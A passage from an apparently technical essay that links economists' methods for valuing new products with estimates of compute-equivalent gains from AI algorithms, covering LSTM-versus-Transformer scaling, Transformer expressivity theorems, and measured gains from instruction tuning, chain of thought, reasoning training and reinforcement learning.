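Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, compared the CES correction with a more flexible method, using sales records for 19 varieties of frozen orange juice from one supermarket near Chicago over 39 four-week periods. Two of the varieties first appeared in the ninth period, and a third was unavailable at times.

The CES estimate compares changes in each juice's share of sales, relative to that of a reference juice, with changes in the quantity sold. Taking changes relative to another product removes every unknown except σ, which came out at 6.62. The equations fitted the data almost perfectly, but part of that fit is automatic because a product's share is calculated partly from the quantity sold.

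The alternative was a quadratic form, in which well-being is the square root of a sum of terms, one for each pair of goods. It allows some juices to be closer substitutes than others, and it gives every good a finite reservation price. But the full version for 19 juices has 190 coefficients, so Diewert and Feenstra added them in stages and stopped at 111, when the estimation was having trouble converging with only 680 observations.

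According to the CES estimate, the arrival of the two new juices made juice buyers 0.83 percent better off. The quadratic estimate was 0.13 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.75 to 0.91 and 0.09 to 0.40, do not overlap.

The gap of about six to one surprised them. They had expected the CES gain to be not much more than twice the quadratic gain, because a quadratic demand curve lies between the straight line and the CES curve. That reasoning holds only if both methods find the same elasticity, but the quadratic form made demand for the juices about three times as elastic because it did not require all 19 to share a single σ. The difference in elasticity therefore accounts for a factor of about three, and the shape of the curve accounts for a factor of about two.

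Diewert and Feenstra still distrust the infinite reservation price. They point out that it does not usually take an infinite price to stop someone buying a product, and they think the CES method may overstate the benefits of variety. The warning is reasonable, but the infinite price can explain very little of this gap, because with σ at 6.62, only about 2 percent of the CES surplus comes from prices above double the actual one. The single elasticity explains more of the gap. It is also hard to say how strongly to prefer the quadratic estimate, because it predicted the prices of several juices poorly and all the data come from one shop.

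The translog, another form with finite reservation prices, gave gains about half as large as CES in two earlier studies that Diewert and Feenstra describe. One of them, by Feenstra and David Weinstein, covered new imports into the United States. It also found that these imports had lowered the profit margins on existing goods, which cannot happen under CES preferences because they keep margins fixed. Adding this benefit brought the total gain back to roughly the CES figure. Bresnahan had expected a new cereal to have this kind of effect.

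### Eleven thousand barcodes

Despite their doubts, Diewert and Feenstra think that statistical agencies could implement the CES method but would find the quadratic one much harder. The number of goods involved supports their view. *Measuring Aggregate Price Indexes with Taste Shocks* (Redding and Weinstein, 2016) uses records of the barcoded goods that American households bought in 104 product groups. The median group had more than 11,000 barcodes. A full quadratic form for that many goods would need over 60 million coefficients, while CES needs one.

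These records also contain too many new goods to study one at a time. On average, 38 percent of the barcodes on sale in a given year had not been on sale the year before, and 37 percent were gone by the next. Redding and Weinstein estimated σ separately for each group. The median was 6.48, and 90 percent of the estimates lay between 5.11 and 8.51, well above 1. Allowing for entry and exit lowered the measured rise in the cost of living by about one percentage point a year.

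They also found a fault in the standard CES index for goods sold in both periods. It assumes that tastes do not change. The invented household, for example, bought five loaves for every train ticket in both years, although bread had become 22 percent more expensive relative to tickets. With σ at 2 and unchanged tastes, it should have cut back to about 3.3 loaves per ticket. If the CES model is right, the household must now like bread more.

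Real shoppers behave in much the same way. If tastes never changed, σ could be calculated directly from the changes in prices and shares between two dates. Redding and Weinstein did this for each group and year and got a median of −2.55, but the results were too scattered to be useful. They therefore treat a stronger liking for a good as if its price had fallen. Spending shows only relative changes in taste, so they also assume that tastes for the continuing goods stay the same on average. For the household's bread and tickets, their formula gives 95.8 instead of 103.3, a large change because there are only two goods. In the barcode records, the formula lowered the measured rise in the cost of living by 0.4 percentage points a year.

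| Index, barcoded goods, 2005 to 2013 | Average rise per year |
|---|---|
| Fixed earlier basket (Laspeyres) | 2.6% |
| CES with the correction for new goods | 1.3% |
| CES with that correction and changing tastes | 0.9% |

The last step is disputable, because a person who has come to prefer bread isn't obviously living more cheaply. Redding and Weinstein accept that an economist may validly hold tastes fixed instead. In their defence, the taste shifts they calculated for each brand agree with what consumers said about the same brands in a marketing company's separate surveys.

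They also answer the complaint that CES is too rigid. With entry, exit and changing tastes set aside, the CES index gave almost the same results as two indices that allow much more flexible substitution, which is good evidence that CES handles ordinary price changes well. But every good in the comparison had a price in both periods, so it doesn't test the correction for new goods. That correction depends on demand at prices nobody charged, where the orange juice study found a large difference between the two forms.

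All these values of σ describe choices within a product group, such as one yogurt over another. Between groups, Redding and Weinstein assume an elasticity of exactly 1, and they keep the list of groups fixed. That is harmless for their purpose, but the same model would give an infinite value for an entirely new group of products. The method is most reliable for a new brand with many close rivals and least reliable for a good unlike anything sold before.

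### New inputs to production

So far the buyers have been households, but many new goods are tools or materials that companies use to make something else. Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, applied the same kind of demand curve to these inputs. The benefit of a new input is the extra output it makes possible, so it can be measured without having to put a number on anyone's well-being.

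His model is of a developing country that combines labour L with many kinds of imported equipment. If x is the quantity of each kind, then

output = L^(1−α) × (x₁^α + x₂^α + …), with α between 0 and 1.

A machine's marginal product rises without limit as its quantity approaches zero, so its reservation price is infinite. But removing a machine takes only its own term out of the sum, so the loss is finite. The elasticity of demand for each machine is 1/(1 − α), which is 2 at Romer's value of α, one half. The supplier then collects half of the extra output, and workers receive the other half as higher wages. The surplus therefore equals spending on the machine, as pq/(σ − 1) gives when σ is 2.

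Romer calls this surplus a Dupuit triangle, after Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who in 1844 worked out when a bridge is worth building. A company that builds a bridge and charges a toll collects less than the bridge is worth to the people who cross it, so some bridges that would be worth their cost never get built. Similarly, a foreign supplier has upfront costs, such as a local service network, before it sells its first machine, and it will stay away if the expected revenue does not cover them.

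He used the model to compare an unexpected 10 percent tariff on imported equipment with an expected one. If the government imposes the tariff unexpectedly, after suppliers have set up in the country, they all stay, companies buy somewhat less from each, and national income falls by 1 percent. If suppliers expect the tariff, about a fifth of them never enter, and national income falls by 19.8 percent. With a 25 percent tariff, the loss is 6.25 percent if it is unexpected and about 47 percent if it is expected. Economists who count only the goods already on sale would find the smaller loss in each case, because their records don't include machines that were never imported.

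Romer calls this "an example, not a general proof". He thinks an elasticity of 2 is too high and makes the losses too large in both versions. But his formula adds up the contributions of the machines, whereas real equipment often works in combination. A lathe, for example, is worth less in a country where nobody can supply the parts to repair it. When inputs depend on one another like this, a missing one also reduces what the others can produce, so adding up separate surpluses would understate the loss.

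## What it means that no amount of compute is enough

The infinite reservation price in Romer's model is an assumption about demand, and an economist who dislikes it can choose a different equation. The matching entry in a compute-equivalent gain is C′, the compute that the older method would need. To call C′ infinite is to make a claim about what the older method can do, and the claim is ambiguous. People who say that no amount of compute would be enough may mean any of five things:

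1. Nobody has tried the older method with enough compute.
2. It would take a finite amount of compute, but more than anyone can afford.
3. The older method's scaling curve has a ceiling below the target.
4. The older method lacks an input or an output that the task requires, such as access to the web.
5. A theorem shows that a model with a certain fixed design cannot do the task.

If a run is merely untried or too expensive, C′ may well exist, and the CEG is then an ordinary number that nobody has measured. If performance has a ceiling or an input is missing, C′ does not exist. A theorem may or may not rule out C′, depending on what it holds fixed.

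### Runs that nobody has tried

For the case of "infinite" compute, Gundlach and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, in which Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) wrote that early image-recognition models "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to match the best later ones. They were explaining why estimates of progress depend so much on the chosen target. An earlier study had used the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, as its target and found that the compute needed to reach it halved every 16 months. Old methods soon reach an easier target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little, but they hardly reach a harder target at all, so better algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress. The choice of target could change the estimated pace about tenfold. "Arbitrary" here covers very large amounts of compute as well as infinite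 ones.

A method can also look useless because nobody has used it at a large enough scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a likely example, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts the problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If the model never succeeds, training has nothing to strengthen. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost always produce no success, and a researcher who stops there will conclude that the method does not work.

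According to Forethought, several studies found that this kind of training levels off much lower on small models than on larger ones with longer initial training. With more compute, the best choice may be a bigger model, so the point where a small model levels off is not the limit of the method. Forethought considers the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, partly because nobody has measured this training's CEG over a range of compute.

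### A gap of 20,000 that is still finite

The LSTM and the Transformer are a better-measured case. Because the gap between them changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues define the CEG as a function f of compute. A model trained with the older algorithm on compute C performs as well as one trained with the newer algorithm on compute C/f(C). This C is the C′ of the four-step definition. On their fitted curves, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP does as well as a Transformer trained with about 3.9 × 10¹⁶, so f(10¹⁸) is about 26.

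The two curves, in the revised version of the paper, are

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093.

The left-hand side is the excess loss, or the loss above the floor of 1.9. Solving each equation for C shows that reaching an excess loss of x takes (39.7/x)^(1/0.067) FLOP for the LSTM and (86.2/x)^(1/0.093) FLOP for the Transformer.

| Excess loss | LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Gap |
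|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 25 |
| 1.0 | 7.3 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | about 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | about 20,000 |

Because the published coefficients are rounded, the top two gaps are slightly below the 7.9 and 29 that Gundlach and colleagues report. Their comparisons stop at an excess loss of 2.5, so the bottom two rows are extrapolations.

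Each halving of the excess loss multiplies the gap by about 18. As a function of the LSTM's compute, the gap is roughly f(C) = C^0.28 / 4,200, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in that compute. The gap has no upper limit, but it is finite at every loss above 1.9. Neither design can reach a loss of exactly 1.9 with any finite amount of compute.

On these curves, a large developer could train an LSTM to an excess loss of 1.0 today, since the run would take only about two and a half times GPT-3's compute. Reaching 0.5 would take some 75,000 times GPT-3's compute, which nobody can afford at present. Forethought mentions a proposal, *AI 2040*, under which training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. The run to 0.5 is more than 200 times too large for today's budget but would fit easily into the 2035 one. Whether a run is affordable therefore depends on the year and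 on who is paying, while the CEG remains 20,000.

### If the LSTM had a floor of its own

Gundlach and colleagues subtract the same 1.9 for both designs because they regard the floor as a property of the text. Even a perfect predictor cannot always tell which word comes next. But a design might also have its own limit, if the text contained patterns that the design could not learn at any size.

Suppose the LSTM's floor were 2.4. The Transformer would still reach a loss of 2.4, an excess of 0.5 over the old floor, with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The LSTM would approach 2.4 without ever reaching it, so the gap, previously 20,000, would be undefined. This is the plateau that Gundlach and colleagues treat as an edge case. Every LSTM that anyone trains would still match some Transformer, so f(C) would exist for every C. Only the values for losses of 2.4 and below would be missing.

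It is hard to tell from small runs which floor is right. The invented curve 2.4 + 56.6 × C^−0.081 has the higher floor, but its steeper slope offsets this at low compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM's loss, floor of 1.9 | LSTM's loss, floor of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| 10²¹ | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.88 | 3.04 |
| 10²⁸ | 2.43 | 2.71 |

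Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, the two curves differ by at most 0.007 in loss. The fit to the LSTM results leaves about 2 percent of their variation unexplained, which over this range means a typical scatter of roughly 0.02 to 0.04. The data would therefore look much the same under either curve. But at a loss of 2.5, which the LSTM can reach on both curves, the CEG is about 9,500 on the published curve and about 60 billion on the invented one.

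Gundlach and colleagues estimated the floor as part of the fit, and it came out close to 1.9 for both the LSTM and the Transformers. This is mild evidence for a shared floor, since we would expect a higher estimate for the LSTM if its floor were higher. But they allowed only values from 1.3 to 2.2, so the fit could not have returned 2.4. They also cite other researchers' fits, which range from 1.68 to 2.01. The one they identify as using the same text collection, at 1.87, is for Transformers, so it cannot show whether an LSTM has a further limit.

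A better test would be to train an LSTM with 10²¹ FLOP, about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute, where the two curves are 0.07 apart. The result might still be disputed, because a badly tuned LSTM would also fall behind the published curve. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

Even with a shared floor, the extrapolation is sensitive to the fitted exponents. Gundlach and colleagues combine the move to Transformers with later improvements and estimate that by 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient in total. Most of that depends on the difference between the two exponents, which is only 0.026. When they made the difference 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Changing the exponent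 without adjusting the coefficient widened the range to between 17 and 2.16 million. This wider range exaggerates the uncertainty, because changing only the exponent also moves the curve away from the measured losses.

The 25 percent is a scenario, not a margin of error. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the choice of floor and the choice of text to cause larger errors. When they refitted the curves with a shared floor anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2, the total changed much less. The LSTM's compute is finite in all of these scenarios only because they all assume that the two designs have the same floor.

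Commentators often quote larger figures from the first version of the paper. Forethought, for example, gives a gap of 91 between the LSTM and the Transformer at 2017 levels of compute, whereas the figure in the revised version is 77. Forethought also gives a total of 21,400, but that covers 2017 to 2025, while the 3,360 covers a different period.

A ceiling may also come from something the researcher holds fixed. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of image recognition, accuracy is the product of two factors, one that grows with compute and one that grows with the number of training images. Neither factor can exceed 1. With AlexNet's 1.28 million images and the methods of 2012, the image factor is about 0.86. Modeled accuracy is then 61 percent at AlexNet's compute and approaches 86 percent as compute goes to infinity. That ceiling applies to adding compute alone, and a developer who also collects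 more images can exceed it. The 86 percent figure is rough (the reported interval for the image factor runs from about 0.77 to 0.91), and the chosen equation would produce a ceiling for any data. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against applying the model far outside the range they fitted.

### Information and actions the model does not have

Sometimes a researcher can be sure that a model's accuracy has a ceiling without fitting a curve. Suppose somebody tosses a coin this morning and asks a language model that finished training last year how it landed. The model receives the same question whether the coin showed heads or tails, so over many tosses it will be right about half the time. Training it with a thousand times more compute wouldn't change that, but a far smaller model that can open a web page with the result can be right every time.

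The same is true of outputs. A model that only produces text cannot press a key, however good its advice on a game would be. This limit seems to apply to most of the agents for which Davidson and colleagues declined to estimate a CEG, such as those that play Minecraft.

Compute can still replace a missing input when the information was available during training. Toolformer could search for facts, but GPT-3 had absorbed many of the same facts from its training text, and a larger model could absorb more. Comparing Toolformer with GPT-3 on factual questions therefore gives a finite CEG. Web search may have a finite CEG on questions covered by the training text, such as the height of a mountain, but no finite CEG on questions about later events, such as this morning's coin toss.

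The older model may also get the missing part from somewhere else. A user can paste the web page into the question, and a programmer can write a few lines of code that turn the model's text into key presses. With that help, the older model may do the task at its present size, with no extra training compute. Whether any amount of compute is enough therefore depends on the whole system, so a researcher has to say what outside help the older model may use before calling a CEG undefined for this reason.

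### What the theorems rule out

Computer scientists have also proved limits on the Transformer itself. A Transformer processes text in a fixed number of layers, called its depth. Within a layer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions at the same time, and the next layer works on the result. A longer question adds positions but no layers, so a model that must answer immediately has the same number of consecutive steps for a long question as for a short one.

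Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey what follows from this in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. They compare Transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. Some gates compute "and", "or" and "not", and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input length n grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. The main result is that a Transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has fixed depth, answers at once and stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision.

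The proof replaces each part of the Transformer with a small circuit that does the same job. Attention, the operation that gathers information across the text, has to average up to n numbers, and its circuit uses majority gates to do this. Each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers has a fixed total depth.

One simple task that seems to lie beyond the limit is deciding from a list of one-way streets whether one can drive from A to B. *Let Me Think!* (2025) presents the theorem as evidence that Transformers cannot do this without intermediate steps. It falls short of proof because nobody has proved that the street problem lies outside TC⁰. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is not even known whether TC⁰ equals PTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) likewise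 describes proving strong lower bounds for general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem.

Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. If they turned out to be equal, the theorem's practical meaning would change completely. Transformers whose width grows as a power of n can solve everything in TC⁰, so they could then solve the street problem without any intermediate steps.

Chain of thought lifts the limit by having the model write intermediate text and read it back before answering, so it can take more consecutive steps on a harder question. For the street problem, it could list the junctions it has reached and add to the list until it finds B or runs out of streets. The added power depends on how much the model is allowed to write.

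| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that takes linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Up to any power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

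For an input of 1,000 words, log n is about 10, so ten or so words of working add nothing in principle. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a related result that T intermediate steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates.

The proofs for longer chains show how a Transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The Transformer's text takes the place of the tape by recording, for each step, what the machine wrote and which way the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the Transformer adds up the moves so far to get the head's position. It then looks back to the last time the head was there and reads the symbol written at that step.

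The results for a linear or polynomial number of steps assume an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the best-matching positions. Working models use a smoother weighting called softmax. With a fixed number of bits of precision, a Transformer that answers at once falls into a smaller class that lacks majority gates. It could do more with unlimited precision, though Kolaitis and Sengupta note that many regard this as unrealistic.

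*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) distinguishes what a model could do with ideal parameters from what it will learn in training. If no parameters solve a problem, training cannot find any, so the limits apply to trained models as well. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. The theorems therefore cannot establish how much chain of thought improves an actual model, which has to be measured.

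For the CEG, the most important assumption is that the input can be arbitrarily long while the depth stays fixed. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) compares making a Transformer wider with making it deeper. If only the width grows, it probably has to grow faster than any power of the input length before the model can solve problems outside TC⁰. But if the number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, the model can solve the street problem without writing out intermediate steps.

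So few layers can be enough because each round of work can double the length of the trips covered. On a map with 100 junctions, the first round finds the pairs of junctions joined by a single street. The second combines these pairs to find every trip of at most two streets, the third finds every trip of at most four, and so on. Eight rounds cover trips of up to 128 streets, and no shortest route between 100 junctions needs more than 99. A Transformer with a moderate number of layers could therefore, in principle, answer every question on a test with maps of this size.

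Developers usually add layers as they scale up. Gundlach and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth constant, so their larger Transformers were also deeper. More training compute then means more layers, but the theorem holds the number of layers fixed. A real test also has a longest question, and a model gets credit for being right most of the time, whereas the theorem concerns models that are right on every input of every length. On such a test, C′ for a Transformer without chain of thought may be finite. The theorem makes CEG undefined only if one defines the older method as a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and the task as answering correctly on inputs of every length.

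## Evidence that particular AI methods raise the ceiling

Researchers can rarely prove whether a method has raised a ceiling in practice, so they mostly have to find out by experiment. They often report a very large CEG. A gain of a thousand or a million could mean that the older method would never catch up, but it could also have several other explanations.

### Large gains in the 2023 survey

In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues estimate that most enhancements have a CEG above 5, and many above 20. Many of these estimates, including the one for Toolformer, are lower bounds that depend on how large a model someone had trained for comparison. A CEG reported as above 220 could be 300 or 3 million, or there might be no finite value.

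The figure of 220 comes from a test of WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a web browser. In this test, WebGPT also wrote several answers to each question and submitted the one that a scoring model rated highest. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With both additions, a model with 760 million parameters improved more than it would have from growing to GPT-3's full 175 billion, which took about 220 times as much compute. GPT-3 was the largest model in the comparison, so the result leaves open whether a still larger one would have matched the gain. The browser probably didn't provide information missing from GPT-3's training text, since most common misconceptions are older than that text.

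The largest lower bound in the survey, 3,900, is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. People first wrote examples of good responses and then rated the model's own. Training on the examples raised judges' preference for the model's responses by more than a 30-fold increase in compute did, and training on the ratings raised it further, by more than a 130-fold increase did. Davidson and colleagues multiplied 30 by 130 to get 3,900. Applied to the smallest version of InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, that figure implies an untuned model of about 5 trillion parameters, nearly 30 times the size of the largest one tested. Multiplying also assumes that the examples would help a very large model as much as a small one.

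They themselves called this figure overly optimistic, because the training aimed at the same human approval that the test measured. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language tests. Here too, the evidence concerns a training run that nobody has tried, and it does not show a ceiling.

### A gain of 1,200,000

For Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, Davidson and colleagues went beyond a lower bound. Google made it by training its PaLM language model further on scientific papers, with the formulas left intact. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, which gives a CEG above 67. To get an exact figure, they assumed that a score rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in compute. If an enhancement adds g points and ten times the compute adds s points, then

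CEG = 10^(g/s).

This gave a CEG of 1,700 for Minerva on MATH. When the model also wrote many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer, the estimate rose to 1,200,000. The same combination had a CEG of only 6 on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that the assumed relationship between compute and scores was at fault.

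Another estimate by Davidson and colleagues shows how the formula produces such numbers. An agent program called LATS scored 71 on a question-answering test where a simpler agent scored 32, a gain of 39 points. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which they took to be a tenfold increase in compute, added 15 points on the same test. The CEG is then 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the tenfold increase had added only 7.5 points, the CEG would have been about 160,000, even though LATS's gain would have been the same. They warn that a high CEG may show only that extra compute does little on the chosen test.

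A rising straight line also eventually passes every score, including scores above 100 percent, so the formula returns a finite CEG even for a method that has stopped improving. Economists face the same difficulty when they extend a demand curve to prices that no shop has charged. Minerva's 1,200,000 comes from the slope and shape of the assumed line, so it doesn't show whether PaLM would have needed an unaffordable training run to reach the same score or would have levelled off first.

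### Chain of thought and agents

Chain of thought is a more promising candidate, since theorems give a reason to expect a limit on models that must answer at once. In the survey, its largest gain was on a task that requires joining letters from several words and keeping track of intermediate results. Writing out the steps improved the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM more than scaling it to 540 billion parameters did, so the CEG is above 67.

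Davidson and colleagues think they overestimated the gains from chain of thought, because PaLM's largest version was trained on too little text for its size and a better-trained model would have been harder to beat. They found much smaller gains in newer models, although on different tests. The letter task is also short, so the theorems do not rule out a finite CEG for it.

Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agents, because a bare language model "cannot perform the task at all". The chemistry agent, for example, could search the web, read laboratory equipment manuals and send instructions to a liquid-handling robot.

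An agent can have a finite CEG on tasks that a bare model can also attempt. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, LATS with GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, for a CEG above 10, though it used about 80 times as much computation per answer. This suggests that the chemistry agent's CEG is undefined because the bare model cannot produce an output, rather than because larger models cannot match agents in general. The chemistry agent is good evidence of an unlocked ability, but that ability belongs to the model and the robot together. Davidson and colleagues proposed comparing agents with other agents, which would give both sides the equipment the task requires.

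### What reasoning training was worth

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. The company trained it, partly by reinforcement learning, to work through problems at length before answering. o1 was probably built from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, although the company has not confirmed this.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models, finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divides that by GPT-4o's compute. The resulting ratio, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the CEG ranged from about 1 to 100,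 with a central estimate of 10.

In a joint article, Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind report that going from GPT-4o to o1 raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 48 to 77 percent, and on the hardest MATH problems from 50 to 95 percent. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. They argue that performance would have barely changed if OpenAI had used that compute for more pre-training instead.

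This is consistent with a CEG of 9, so it does not establish a ceiling. If nine times the compute adds 29 points, and equal percentage increases in compute add about the same number of points, then 10 percent more compute adds a little over one point. Reasoning training was a far better use of a small budget, but a much larger budget for pre-training might still have reached 77 percent.

The estimate of 10 could be too high or too low. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so part of the gain comes from computation that isn't counted in training compute. By comparing versions of Anthropic's Claude, Epoch AI attributed roughly equal shares of the gain to the training and to the longer thinking, which would split a tenfold gain into two factors of about three. The estimate could be too low because OpenAI's older models had improved through better pre-training methods as well as more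 compute. The fitted curve attributes all of that progress to compute, so it understates how much compute catching up would take, and therefore the CEG.

Matching a larger CEG with compute alone might require more text than is available. Epoch AI notes that a pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025 could be "a purely fictional hypothetical", because there was not enough text to support it. Text written by other models could fill the gap, but would probably change how performance grows with compute. If the available text is fixed, an older method might therefore have a ceiling that it would not have if developers could collect more, as with the fixed set of images in image recognition.

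The evidence supports a finite and fairly ordinary CEG for the gain measured on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. Reasoning training may have unlocked some harder task, but comparing o1 with GPT-4o on these tests can't establish that.

### Separating the ceiling from the speed

To find a ceiling, a researcher needs a curve that is allowed to have one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such a curve to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers:

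R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, and R₀ is that share at the start. A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply it improves around that point. If B is 2, the model has made 90 percent of the gain at three times C_mid and 99 percent at ten times C_mid.

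The experiments used to develop and test ScaleRL, a training recipe, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others, with 16 attempts at each. The first round changed one choice at a time in a basic recipe, using about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. The best choices were then combined into ScaleRL and undone one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each.

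| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 in the basic recipe; little difference in ScaleRL at 8 billion parameters | No clear gain |
| A newer rule for turning rewards into changes to the model | Much higher in the basic recipe; about the same in ScaleRL | Higher (B of 2.01 instead of 1.77 in ScaleRL) |
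| Generating answers continuously instead of in separate rounds | About the same | Much higher |
| Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens (word pieces) instead of 14,000 | Higher | Lower at first |
| More problems in each training step | Higher | Lower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute |

Khatri and colleagues list the selection of training problems among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but in the first round, dropping problems the model had already mastered raised the fitted ceiling.

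The arithmetic result is the simplest example of a raised ceiling. The software that generated answers and the software that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities, which disrupted training. On the fitted curves, fixing this raised the basic recipe's ceiling from a success rate of 0.52 to 0.61, so the recipe could reach 0.55 only with the fix. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so a difference of 0.09 is unlikely to be chance. But the fix made little difference once the rest of the recipe was better. The ceiling of 0.52 therefore applied to one combination of choices, and a developer could also get past it by changing something else.

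Even an error of 0.02 matters when the target is close to the ceiling. Solving the formula for compute gives

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B).

Suppose a model starts at 0.25, B is 2, and the target is 0.51. If A is 0.54, the model needs 2.9 times C_mid to reach the target. If A is 0.52, it needs 5.1 times C_mid, and if A is 0.50, it never reaches the target. A could vary this much between repeated runs of the same recipe, so a researcher could easily report a finite CEG from one run and an undefined one from the next.

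Longer training runs give stronger evidence about whether performance has a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve with a ceiling to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the same curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly, so the early results could not show which would hold. When training continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code flattened out as the curve predicted.

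Khatri and colleagues' formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Within those limits, their long runs are the best evidence here for a ceiling on an actual training method, though a developer could use more compute on a larger model.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two model sizes at a much larger scale, applying the same reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters and one with 104 billion. The larger model reached 89 percent on a 2024 mathematics contest after 3,600 steps, and the smaller reached 72 percent after 5,200. They describe the larger model as having a higher ceiling. But both models were still improving, so the scores don't show where either would have stopped.

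### New abilities or better odds

A model's success rate on one attempt doesn't show whether reinforcement learning taught it to solve problems it couldn't solve before or made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

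If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model, before reinforcement learning, solves each 5 percent of the time. It scores 5 percent with one attempt per problem and 99.9 percent with 128. If training then makes the model solve the first problem every time and the second never, it scores 50 percent however many attempts it gets.

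Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems, using several sizes of Qwen and a Llama model. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, success on one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while success within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

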